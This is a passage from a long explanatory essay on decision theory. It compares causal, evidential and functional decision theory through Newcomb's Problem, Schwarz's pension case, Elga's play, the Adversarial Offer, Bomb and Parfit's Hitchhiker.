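He thinks one-boxers do better to offer the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer than followers of CDT in Newcomb's Problem, and the best explanation is that EDT gives them rational advice and CDT doesn't. This version doesn't assume that EDT is true, but it fails if something else explains the difference better.

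### A good choice from bad options

Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed another explanation in 1978, and Lewis endorsed it in 1981. They consider one-boxing irrational, and the predictor richly rewards people it expects to one-box, so irrational people get to choose from better options. A one-boxer nearly always chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller sum, while a two-boxer nearly always chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the larger. On this view, the two-boxer made the better choice despite ending up poorer.

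Greene points out that the predictor doesn't literally reward irrationality, though people often summarise the reply that way. The predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is rational. Greene doubts that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant anything stronger, and thinks their followers should simply accept that rational people end up worse off.

Wells supports the reply with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others tend to two-box, one-boxers will tend to get rich, but nobody would credit their decision theory, because their eye colour explains their wealth. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. He thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's Problem are rich because they have that property,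 just as blue-eyed people in Bluecomb are rich because of their eye colour.

This is a good answer to a follower of EDT, but it works less well against FDT. A follower of FDT also takes both boxes in Bluecomb, as she does when the predictor reads a gene. But if the predictor models her reasoning, she denies that her options were fixed independently of her decision, and Wells's analogy doesn't address that claim.

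Followers of EDT can also dispute whether the one-boxer really had the option of winning $1,001,000. Almost nobody who tries to win that amount succeeds, because the predictor foresees the attempt. Ahmed objects that anyone who appeals to such opportunities must also say that certain opportunities are open to people in Frankfurt cases, where someone acts of his own accord but a hidden bystander would have made him do the same thing if he had been about to do otherwise.

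### A pension for two-boxers

Two-boxers would have a quicker answer if they could find a problem in which they ended up richer. Lewis looked for one and conjectured that none exists. Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* (2012) describes a case that comes close.

You care only about how much money you can spend today. Each morning you receive a pension of either $100 or $1,000. A psychologist then studies your brain and offers you two boxes. The transparent one holds $10. The opaque one holds $100 if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. He is right about 99% of the time. Your pension is $1,000 if you took both boxes yesterday and $100 if you took only the opaque one.

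| | Pension | Usual winnings from the boxes | Usual total | Total when the psychologist is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always one-boxes | $100 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Someone who always two-boxes | $1,000 | $10 | $1,010 | $1,110 |

The averages are $199 and $1,011 a day. You already have your pension when you choose, so today's choice can't change it or give you evidence about it. The remaining choice is a small Newcomb's Problem. A follower of EDT expects $99 from one box and $11 from both, so she one-boxes. A follower of CDT takes both, because the transparent box adds $10.

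The two-boxers could now ask the one-boxers why they aren't rich. Schwarz says this would be unfair, because the two-boxers don't care about tomorrow's pension and choose only to get the extra $10. The $1,000 pension is a side effect, and the scheme could just as well have favoured one-boxers. He thinks the one-boxers' taunt in Newcomb's Problem is unfair in much the same way.

The two-boxers arguably earned their pensions, since each day's choice causes the next day's payment. A follower of EDT who cared about tomorrow would take both boxes too, so her poverty may come from her strange lack of concern for her own future. Schwarz avoids this problem in a second version, with an infinite row of copies of you who each care only about their own money. Each copy's pension depends on what the previous copy did. One-boxers still usually get $200 and two-boxers $1,010, but no copy benefits from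 its own earlier choices.

The case doesn't quite refute Lewis. According to Wells, Lewis's considered claim was that a follower of EDT can never be certain, when she chooses, that the supposedly irrational option has been richly rewarded in advance and the rational one hasn't. If she were certain of this, the supposedly irrational option would be the better news, so EDT would recommend it. In Schwarz's case, the large reward goes with an earlier choice or with someone else's. Newcomb's Revenge avoids Lewis's obstacle in a similar way, because the predictor pays for a choice in another problem.

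But Schwarz's pension doesn't make followers of FDT poor if they choose whole policies. If all the copies run the same decision function, a policy of two-boxing also determines what the previous copy did. Two-boxing is then worth about $1,011 and one-boxing about $199, so a follower of FDT two-boxes and does as well as a follower of CDT. She can't match the follower of CDT this way in Newcomb's Revenge.

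### Experts who shock themselves

The claim that two-boxers make the best of bad options sounds less convincing when the options are painful. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play about Professor Causey, an expert in CDT who keeps putting his finger into wall sockets and getting shocked. He tells a visitor, Ms Neutra, that he does it to get fewer shocks. Each socket scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it.

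| | Socket predicted a touch | Socket predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | A slightly worse shock | Nothing |
| Touch it | A shock | A pleasant melody |

Touching the socket is better in both columns, and the socket has made its prediction before Causey acts. But the predictions are so accurate that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the worse shock. Only people who have studied CDT keep getting shocked. Children and new students walk past unharmed, and cats soon learn to stay away.

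Elga lists three replies for a defender of CDT. One is that someone like Causey will usually get a shock whatever he does, so he has no reason to be embarrassed about choosing the milder one. This is the same as Gibbard and Harper's reply, and opponents can again dispute what his options are. Another is that Causey should turn himself into someone who leaves sockets alone, or find a job in another building. He may be irrational for not doing so, but CDT doesn't tell him to stay as he is.

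The remaining reply is that these sockets look so much like ordinary ones that readers can't help judging him as if he were touching an ordinary socket. Opponents can answer that touching an ordinary socket is silly because people who touch one usually get shocked and people who leave it alone usually don't, and that the same is true of Causey's sockets.

In the next scene, Ms Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT and wants to spare her guests pain. Evidentia gets out a stun gun. Last week a device predicted whether she would use it on Neutra today, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Firing the gun is therefore strong evidence that Neutra will have had one shock in total rather than twenty. Neutra knows what happened last week and tries to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears. If Evidentia knew, she would have no reason to fire, and the device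 would have predicted that and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

Elga thinks the two cases have the same structure. If Causey should leave the sockets alone because of what touching them indicates, Evidentia should fire the gun. Neutra finds both professors irrational, but Elga doesn't. He suspects that incidental details mislead our intuitions in at least one case. He says a defender of either theory should explain why the opposite answer is tempting.

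The play is no less a problem for FDT than for CDT. If both devices model people's reasoning, a follower of FDT leaves the sockets alone and fires the gun. If she chooses whole policies, she doesn't need to cover her ears, because she would fire even after learning that Neutra had no shocks last week. So defenders of FDT can't use Causey's burnt fingers against CDT unless they are also willing to defend firing the gun.

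### When everyone has the same chances

Wells allows that wealth can be evidence of rationality. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a bill for $4,000, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. Both groups face the same odds, so the people who pay are poorer because they choose badly.

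He then adds a predictor to construct a case against EDT. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether you will pay for it. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and it predicts you will take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the bill and it predicts you will pay. Otherwise, a second coin determines whether the light is on or off. You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 not to look.

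To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the predictor never errs. If the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that it certainly holds the cheque, for a gain of $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-third chance of the bill:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(6{,}000)-\tfrac{1}{3}(4{,}000)\approx 2{,}667$$

So a follower of EDT pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free is conclusive evidence that she will lose $4,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $3,667, so she pays then too. She can work out beforehand that she would lose $2,000 on average if she looked, but $1,000 on average if she paid the $2,000 fee and then took the box for free, so she pays the fee. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

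One could say that the follower of EDT loses only because she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves in this problem either, and they still do better.

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells's example could describe any of four different problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them, though they typically have better opportunities. He also gives a case where followers of CDT have the same opportunities and end up worse off. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the two people in Wells's example start with different evidence, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's Problem, where one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers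 expect an empty one. If different expectations make the comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT fails too.

To avoid the complaint altogether, Weatherson offers a game in which everyone has the same expectations at the point where they disagree. A player sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has accurately predicted her strategy, then guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are:

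| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces "Up" on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT announces "Down", because she expects 44 from that and only 34 from "Up". But her announcements tell the demon how the coin landed, so she averages 42 over the whole game. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" on tails as well, so the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and the player averages 127.

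Weatherson doesn't think this shows that EDT is wrong. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, followers of EDT end up richer, even though that number makes no difference to what either theory recommends. The theories disagree only about what to do on tails, and the 400 is available only on heads. He concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently rely on the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) had already argued that it leads to deadlock, and that a newer version by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden doesn't break the deadlock.

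Weatherson leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can use the argument. His game is no problem for them, since a follower of FDT who chooses a whole policy takes the 400 into account. She announces "Up" whichever way the coin lands and averages 127. If the 400 were replaced by a number below 60, she would play as a follower of EDT does and average 42. She also gains $1,000 on average in Wells's problem, because no policy of hers can change how the coin landed. Newcomb's Revenge is a more serious problem for her, because she ends up poorer even if she considers every policy open to her in that problem.

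### Judging theories by their results

Greene thinks we should test decision theories much as a pharmacist tests medicines, by working out what happens when people use them. The tests are thought experiments in which people have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate. The result depends on what we vary. If we vary only the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. If we vary the theory that people follow and let the predictor respond to it, people whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get $1,000,000 and the rest usually get $1,000.

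According to Greene, a defender of CDT and a defender of one-boxing can agree that causal effects are what matter but disagree about whether to measure the effects of acts or of theories. He calls a theory "success-first" if it aims to do well when theories are measured by their effects over many kinds of problem. EDT falls short because its followers take both boxes when both are transparent, and so usually find that the box that could have held the million is empty. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million does better. FDT recommends this behaviour, which Wells regards as insane.

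Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene excludes tests that reward or punish people for the theory they follow. He compares such a test to judging a flu treatment after someone has poisoned all the patients who took it. He also requires that people were able to adopt a theory before the prediction, since otherwise their theory couldn't have affected it.

Newcomb's Revenge can meet these conditions, because its predictor ignores people's reasons and the real agent has no false beliefs. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene does not limit the tests to behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

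Once we include Newcomb's Revenge, no theory with a fixed answer to Newcomb's Problem can do best in both problems. This fits Greene's suspicion that no theory gets the best results in every admissible test. He calls a theory a better guide to rationality to the extent that it outperforms others in the tests we are studying. The ranking therefore depends, as in Geropy's comparison, on which problems we include and how much each one counts.

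So whether one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem is rational may depend on how common some other predictor is. A supporter of success-first theories could accept this and compare it to medicine, where the best treatment for a fever depends on which diseases are going around. But she could no longer say that one-boxers' wealth in Newcomb's Problem is enough to show that they chose well.

### Losing money that you could have kept

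The arguments so far compare people who follow different theories, so a defender of the poorer group can always blame the options that group was given. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look instead for a problem in which someone who follows CDT loses money he could have kept by walking away.

In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she was wrong, so her expected profit is

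$$1-0.25\times 3=0.25$$

A follower of EDT buys nothing, and so does a follower of FDT if the seller models his reasoning. A follower of CDT buys a box. To see why, let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money if she predicted either of the other two outcomes, and the same goes for box 2. The two boxes' probabilities of containing money therefore add up to

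$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\ge 1$$

At least one box must then be at least 50% likely to contain $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by paying $1 for it. But he knows in advance that he will regret the purchase, because once he has paid, he can take his own choice as evidence and will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Unlike a two-boxer in Newcomb's Problem, he can't say that he made the best of bad options, because he could have kept his dollar. He can say that buying was the better option given the probabilities he had when he chose, but he also knew that people who reason as he does lose 25 cents on average.

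The most direct reply is that the seller may be unable to predict him. If he chooses between the boxes by tossing a coin that she can't foresee, he finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT allows him to toss a coin when the boxes seem equally good but never requires it. The seller also only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. At least one box still looks worth $1.05 or more to him, which is above the $1 price, but a box he buys is worth only 94.5 cents on average.

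They also consider a seller who can see whether the buyer is tossing a coin and empties both boxes if he is. A buyer who follows CDT then has a causal reason not to toss it, and he is back in the original problem. Such sellers are hardly less realistic than Newcomb's predictor, though a defender of CDT might call them unrealistic. And if the buyer is a computer program whose code the seller can read, she can predict its choice perfectly.

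In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

Schwarz defends CDT against a similar example from Ahmed in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He says an agent controls only the choice in front of her and should treat her later choices like someone else's. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can each make the best choice available to them and still end up worse off than if both had cooperated. On that view, the buyer is right to pay on Monday, given what he expects to do on Tuesday. This may justify the Monday payment, but it doesn't defend CDT in the original offer, where the buyer makes only one choice.

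Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example devastating for the orthodox form of CDT, but it doesn't follow that anyone should one-box. They describe a modified CDT in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty on one set and box 2 on another, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, go further and reject the principle of causal dominance itself, but still defend two-boxing with a different argument.

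Newcomb's Revenge can't be used against FDT the way the Adversarial Offer can be used against CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't expect a theory's followers to win the most money in every problem, but they object when those followers hand over money they could have kept. In Newcomb's Revenge, a follower of FDT gets $1,000 and would have had nothing if she had declined to play. If someone charged her to play, she would pay no more than $1,000, because she would expect the opaque box to be empty. A follower of CDT would also pay at most $1,000 to play Newcomb's Problem.

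## Bomb: a loss in a problem that defenders accept as fair

In a case called Bomb, a follower of FDT burns to death when she could have paid $100 to live. She turns down something she could have had, which she never does in Newcomb's Revenge. Bomb comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, one of the few public discussions of FDT by an academic philosopher.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent's choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent took Right, and put nothing there otherwise. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and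 will never again face a choice that someone has predicted, so she can't gain from a reputation.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left.

### Why a follower of FDT takes Left

Followers of EDT and CDT value each box given that they have seen a bomb in Left. A follower of FDT uses the observation only to identify which output she is choosing, so she asks what would happen if her decision function returned "Left" on seeing a bomb. In that case the simulated agent would almost certainly have taken Left too, and Left would be empty.

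We can compare the two policies by writing *D* for the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as her life.

| What she does if she sees a bomb | Cost if the predictor is right | Cost if the predictor is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | $0 | *D* | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* |
| Takes Right | $100 | $0 | Almost exactly $100 |

(In the second row, a mistaken predictor leaves the box empty, so the agent sees no bomb and takes Left for free.) Taking Left is the better policy when

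$$10^{-24}\,D<100,\quad\text{or}\quad D<10^{26}$$

Someone who values her life at a trillion dollars should count the risk as costing a trillionth of a dollar. She could reply that losing her life is worse than losing any amount of money, but then she could never accept the slightest extra risk of death to save money, and people accept such risks whenever they drive to a cheaper shop.

### The bomb is in the box

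MacAskill objects that this calculation no longer matters once the agent knows where the bomb is. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint more bluntly: "The bomb is in the box."

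One could object that nobody is ever completely certain of an empirical fact. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times, so someone who would take Left and finds a note saying it contains a bomb should think a prank much more likely than a mistake. MacAskill replies that similar principles would cover near-certainty. We can also stipulate that she has checked the bomb.

One can accept Guaranteed Payoffs without accepting CDT. A reader who replied to Bentham's Bulldog on LessWrong thought the objection assumed CDT, because the same reasoning would support two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem. But followers of EDT one-box there and still take Right in Bomb, because they treat an act as evidence only about things they don't know, and the agent in Bomb already knows where the bomb is.

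Other defenders of FDT reject Guaranteed Payoffs itself. In a LessWrong thread called *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, an AI alignment researcher says that it rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour. Paying a lost bet is an example. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $2 or losing $1, with someone who can predict whether you would pay up. The bet is worth 50 cents to you on average. But if you lose, you know you are better off keeping your dollar, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep it. The other person foresees this and doesn't pay you when you win.

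A defender of the principle can say that, before the coin lands, you should bind yourself to pay. That would get you the 50 cents, but a defender who says this concedes that people do well by sometimes carrying out acts they know to be worse for them.

### When both boxes are transparent

Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes raises the same issue, but only money is at stake. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz thinks the rational choice there is to take both boxes, although people who take only one usually end up far richer.

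His description of the case doesn't say which choice the predictor forecasts. Someone could resolve to take both boxes if she sees the million and only the empty box if she doesn't, which would make any forecast wrong. We can fix this by supposing that the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box, and is right 99% of the time. A follower of FDT then leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. If she sees an empty box, she takes both, because that choice doesn't affect the forecast. She averages $990,010, compared with $11,000 for someone who always takes both.

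If the predictor instead works out what she would do on seeing an *empty* box, and fills the box if she would leave the $1,000 behind, the problem becomes a version of Bomb with money at stake. When the box is full, a follower of FDT takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. When the predictor has made a mistake, she sees an empty box, takes only that one, and gets nothing. She averages $990,990, but in one case out of a hundred she turns down $1,000 that she can see, for no benefit she will ever receive.

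Schwarz considers such recommendations insane. In his own example, a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably and targets only those he expects to pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

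He adds that FDT's supposed success depends on how we measure it. Among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay do far better, but those who refuse may do better if we count how often people get blackmailed. An engineer building a successful agent would care about the second comparison, but she wouldn't need FDT. She could build a follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. This works for blackmail because pride changes what the agent wants, but it doesn't help someone in Bomb who wants only to live and to keep her $100.

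Another of Schwarz's cases has no predictor. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You would much rather exist and be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably never have been born. So under FDT, you should have the child and be miserable, even though you already exist.

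### Can the note tell her anything?

Some defenders of FDT think the setup of Bomb is flawed. If the predictor simulates exactly what the agent will experience, the simulated agent must read the same note. The predictor therefore has to write the note before she runs the simulation, and only after running it does she decide whether to place the bomb. So the note can't carry information about the bomb.

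If the boxes were closed and the note were uninformative, Bomb would be an ordinary Newcomb problem. A follower of EDT would then take Left too, because taking it would be excellent evidence that it held no bomb.

The note in Bomb can be reliable only if the predictor is a counterfactual one, because a straight predictor doesn't visibly change the situation in response to her forecast. The counterfactual predictor models how the agent would respond to a bomb and a note, then sets out both if the agent would take Right and neither if the agent would take Left. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog at first doubted that a consistent version of the case existed, but then worked out something close to this. The reader accepted that the case was coherent, but not that it refutes FDT.

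MacAskill's boxes are open, so the agent could see the bomb without a note. The repair is still needed because the simulated agent must also see a bomb.

It also answers another LessWrong reader's question about why a follower of FDT shouldn't adopt the rule "take Left, unless you see evidence of a bomb". With the repaired predictor, this rule costs $100 nearly every time, because the simulated agent sees a bomb and takes Right. If the predictor only simulated someone with no evidence either way, the rule would work very well. The simulated agent would take Left, so the box would almost always be empty, and in the rare case when it held a bomb, the real agent would see it and pay $100 to take Right.

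People disagree about whether the scene in Bomb is real, because the predictor models a response to something that may never happen. A commenter on Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argued that if the agent would take Left, the scene exists almost entirely in the predictor's imagination, and that readers are wrong to assume it takes place. Another commenter replied that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. MacAskill is entitled to stipulate that the scene is happening, since an error rate of one in a trillion trillion makes it improbable but not impossible.

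If the agent can't tell whether she is simulated, and cares about the real agent, even CDT can support either box, depending on which she expects to take. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly simulated, because a simulated agent always sees a bomb and a real agent who would take Left almost never does. She can then save the real agent $100 by taking Left. If she expects to take Right, she is about as likely to be real as simulated, because real and simulated agents who would take Right see bombs about equally often. Taking Left then has roughly an even chance of killing her, so she takes Right. MacAskill rules out this doubt by stipulating that she is certain what each act will cause.

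### Should one rare case count against a theory?

Heighn, a LessWrong writer, accepts that FDT recommends Left and says this is the right choice. Someone whose theory tells her to take Left will almost never see a bomb, so she keeps both her life and her $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Heighn quotes a comment by the user Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed, when we should judge them by what they knew at the time.

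But the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash. The agent in Bomb is more like someone who boards after learning that it will.

Bentham's Bulldog and his readers argued over the same point in 2026. One reader invented "Lottery Decision Theory", which recommends paying $100 for a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of $1 million. We could make the theory look good by describing the rare case in which the ticket will win, though the buyer doesn't know it, but nobody would accept this as an argument for buying tickets. The reader thought Bomb made FDT look bad in the same way, by starting from the one case where FDT fails.

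Bentham's Bulldog answered that a theory of rational choice must give the right answer in every case, however rare, just as a single wrong verdict about what to do would refute utilitarianism. He didn't mean that a theory fails whenever its followers are unlucky. Other readers pointed out that anyone who *knew* a lottery ticket would win should buy it, and that the agent in Bomb can see the bomb. Her knowledge is the important difference between Bomb and an ordinary lottery. Someone who loses a good gamble hasn't made a mistake, but the agent in Bomb isn't gambling when she chooses.

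A defender of FDT can say that the agent chose the gamble as a policy, and that a policy is useless if she drops it whenever it turns out badly. This is a better reply than pointing out that the case is rare, because it doesn't have to be rare. Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor that puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off their own leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years later. It is right 99.9% of the time, so about 999 of every 1,000 followers of FDT would wake up, and thirty years later all of them would cut off a leg. Their defenders would have to say that it is worth losing a leg to wake up, even though by then nobody can put them back to sleep.

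The dispute is therefore about what a decision theory should evaluate. MacAskill draws an analogy with chess, where checkmate settles who has won, but a player needs other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early, to choose her moves. Similarly, a decision theory can be a standard for which acts are right or a procedure for making decisions that serves people well. He thinks CDT and EDT are standards, and that Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to be offering a procedure. Heighn agrees that FDT is meant to bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, even if its recommendations are strange in cases like Bomb.

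"Over her lifetime" has to mean an average over all the ways things might have gone, since taking Left ends this agent's life. MacAskill doubts that we should judge her choice by how she does in worlds she isn't in. But his further claim that FDT does badly on "any precisification" of utility achieved goes too far, because on an average over what the predictor might have done, taking Left costs almost nothing and taking Right costs about $100.

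*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a late post in a long debate, lists four disagreements, the first of which is whether the rational act can differ from what the best kind of agent would do. Some people suspect such disagreements are largely verbal. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks academics and LessWrong users mostly differ over what decision theory is for and how to use words like "right". That may explain why they misunderstand each other, but they would still give opposite advice to an agent who has to take one of the boxes.

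### Bomb as ransomware

The decision theorist who distinguished straight from counterfactual predictors thinks that the second kind turns a decision problem into a game. In the example, a criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to unlock it. Encrypting the data corresponds to placing the bomb, paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing to pay, which means losing the data, corresponds to taking Left. A failed attack wastes the criminal's time and attracts the police, so the criminal attacks only after predicting that the company will pay.

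A company that follows CDT would pay once attacked, so it gets attacked. A company that follows FDT would refuse, so the criminal leaves it alone unless he wrongly predicts that it would pay. If he does, the FDT company loses its data and gets nothing in return. Plenty of people would defend its refusal, because a policy of never paying normally protects it.

As Nicolas Macé notes, we can treat a perfect predictor as a second player who observes the agent's act and then makes the best response to it. Game theorists call the agent a Stackelberg leader and the predictor a Stackelberg follower. A participant in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, expected game theorists to get the right answer once these problems were specified in enough detail. On this view, people's theories of choice may be fine,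 and their mistake is to formalise the problem badly when it contains a good predictor.

The ransomware case makes refusing look more sensible, partly because the criminal has a reason to leave refusers alone, whereas MacAskill's predictor has no stated interests. A real company might also expect further attacks, which gives even a follower of CDT a reason to refuse. Without future attacks, a company that has just lost its data is in the same position as the agent in Bomb. It knows that paying $100 would be better, and it can no longer deter this criminal.

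The same decision theorist complains that setting a horrible death against $100 tempts us to choose the safe option out of fear. We can test this by making the bomb destroy $1,000 of the agent's property and letting the predictor err 1% of the time. Taking Left then costs $10 on average, and taking Right costs about $99. An agent who sees the bomb still knows that Left will cost her $900 more than Right. Taking Left seems much less mad here, which suggests that the horror of burning partly explains our reaction to MacAskill's example. But taking Left still violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as much as it did in the original.

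### What separates Bomb from Newcomb's Revenge

Followers of FDT can do badly in both cases, for different reasons.

| | Bomb | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor forecasts | Her choice in Bomb, if she saw the bomb | Her choice in Newcomb's Problem |
| What FDT recommends | Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right | Both boxes, as CDT and EDT do |
| Could she do better when she chooses? | Yes, by paying $100 | No |
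| How followers of FDT do on average | Better than followers of CDT | Worse than followers of CDT |

Defenders of FDT can't dismiss Bomb as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 definition allows payoffs to depend on what an agent would do in the dilemma at hand, including what she would do in circumstances that never arise, and the bomb's placement depends on this. One defender on LessWrong compares Bomb to the fair problems in which FDT wins. Yudkowsky's stricter definition from 2010 would exclude Bomb, because someone who would take Left almost never gets to make the choice that the predictor forecast. But it would exclude the transparent version of Newcomb's Problem for the same reason, and defenders of FDT count that problem as a success.

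Because FDT's defenders accept Bomb as fair, they have to defend taking Left, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge they only have to explain why being poorer doesn't count against FDT.

Bomb therefore supports the objection that FDT recommends acts the agent knows are worse. It doesn't show that followers of FDT end up worse off on average, since they almost always keep the $100 that everyone else pays. Newcomb's Revenge shows that they can end up worse off on average, but FDT makes no bad recommendation in that problem.

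A critic who uses both Bomb and Newcomb's Revenge against FDT needs a different standard for each. If she judges each act by what it causes after the prediction is made, FDT fails in Bomb, but its followers do nothing wrong in Newcomb's Revenge. If she judges dispositions by how well the agents who have them do, she can hold Newcomb's Revenge against FDT, but Bomb then counts in its favour. She can still argue that FDT has trouble on either standard, but on the second she also has to show that predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge should count and are common enough to matter.

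## Parfit's Hitchhiker and the world that predictors and agents share

How common a kind of predictor is depends partly on why anyone would make such predictions. The predictors in Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge give money away for no stated reason, so we can't tell from their descriptions which one an agent is more likely to meet. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the predictor is a driver who wants to be paid and so has a reason to predict what the hitchhiker will do.

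### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers a passing stranger a large reward for driving him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, because he blushes or his voice gives him away. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert. He can't solve this by deciding on the spot to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do.

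Decision theorists have since raised the stakes. In Yudkowsky's version, which the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page quotes, the passenger is running out of water and will soon die, and the driver is perfectly selfish and an expert at reading faces. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, make dying as bad for the passenger as losing $1,000,000, and have the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy.

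When a follower of CDT reaches the city, she keeps her money, because paying no longer gets her anything. A follower of EDT keeps hers too, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" in the city. If the driver's forecast depends on that output, her expected costs are

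$$\text{Pay: } 0.99\,(1{,}000)+0.01\,(1{,}000{,}000)=10{,}990$$

$$\text{Refuse: } 0.99\,(1{,}000{,}000)=990{,}000$$

So she pays, even though she is already safe. Paying would be the better policy even if the driver were much less accurate than this, as long as he was right even slightly more than half the time.

Paying is better by $979,010, the same amount that one-boxers gain when both boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts what people do on seeing the million. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent and ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the stories evoke different images, of money left in a box and of death in a desert, or that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't rely much on intuitions that change with the story. But a two-boxer can instead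 conclude that the only reason for the passenger to pay is that betrayal is wrong, and that taking $1,000 from a box betrays nobody.

### Why drivers look for people who pay

Schwarz thought we would need to know more about the world to say whether one-boxers or two-boxers do better. Suppose predictors and agents share a world where forecasting takes effort and forecasters gain or lose by acting on their forecasts. Predictors who lose money will tend to give up, so some kinds of predictor will be more common than others.

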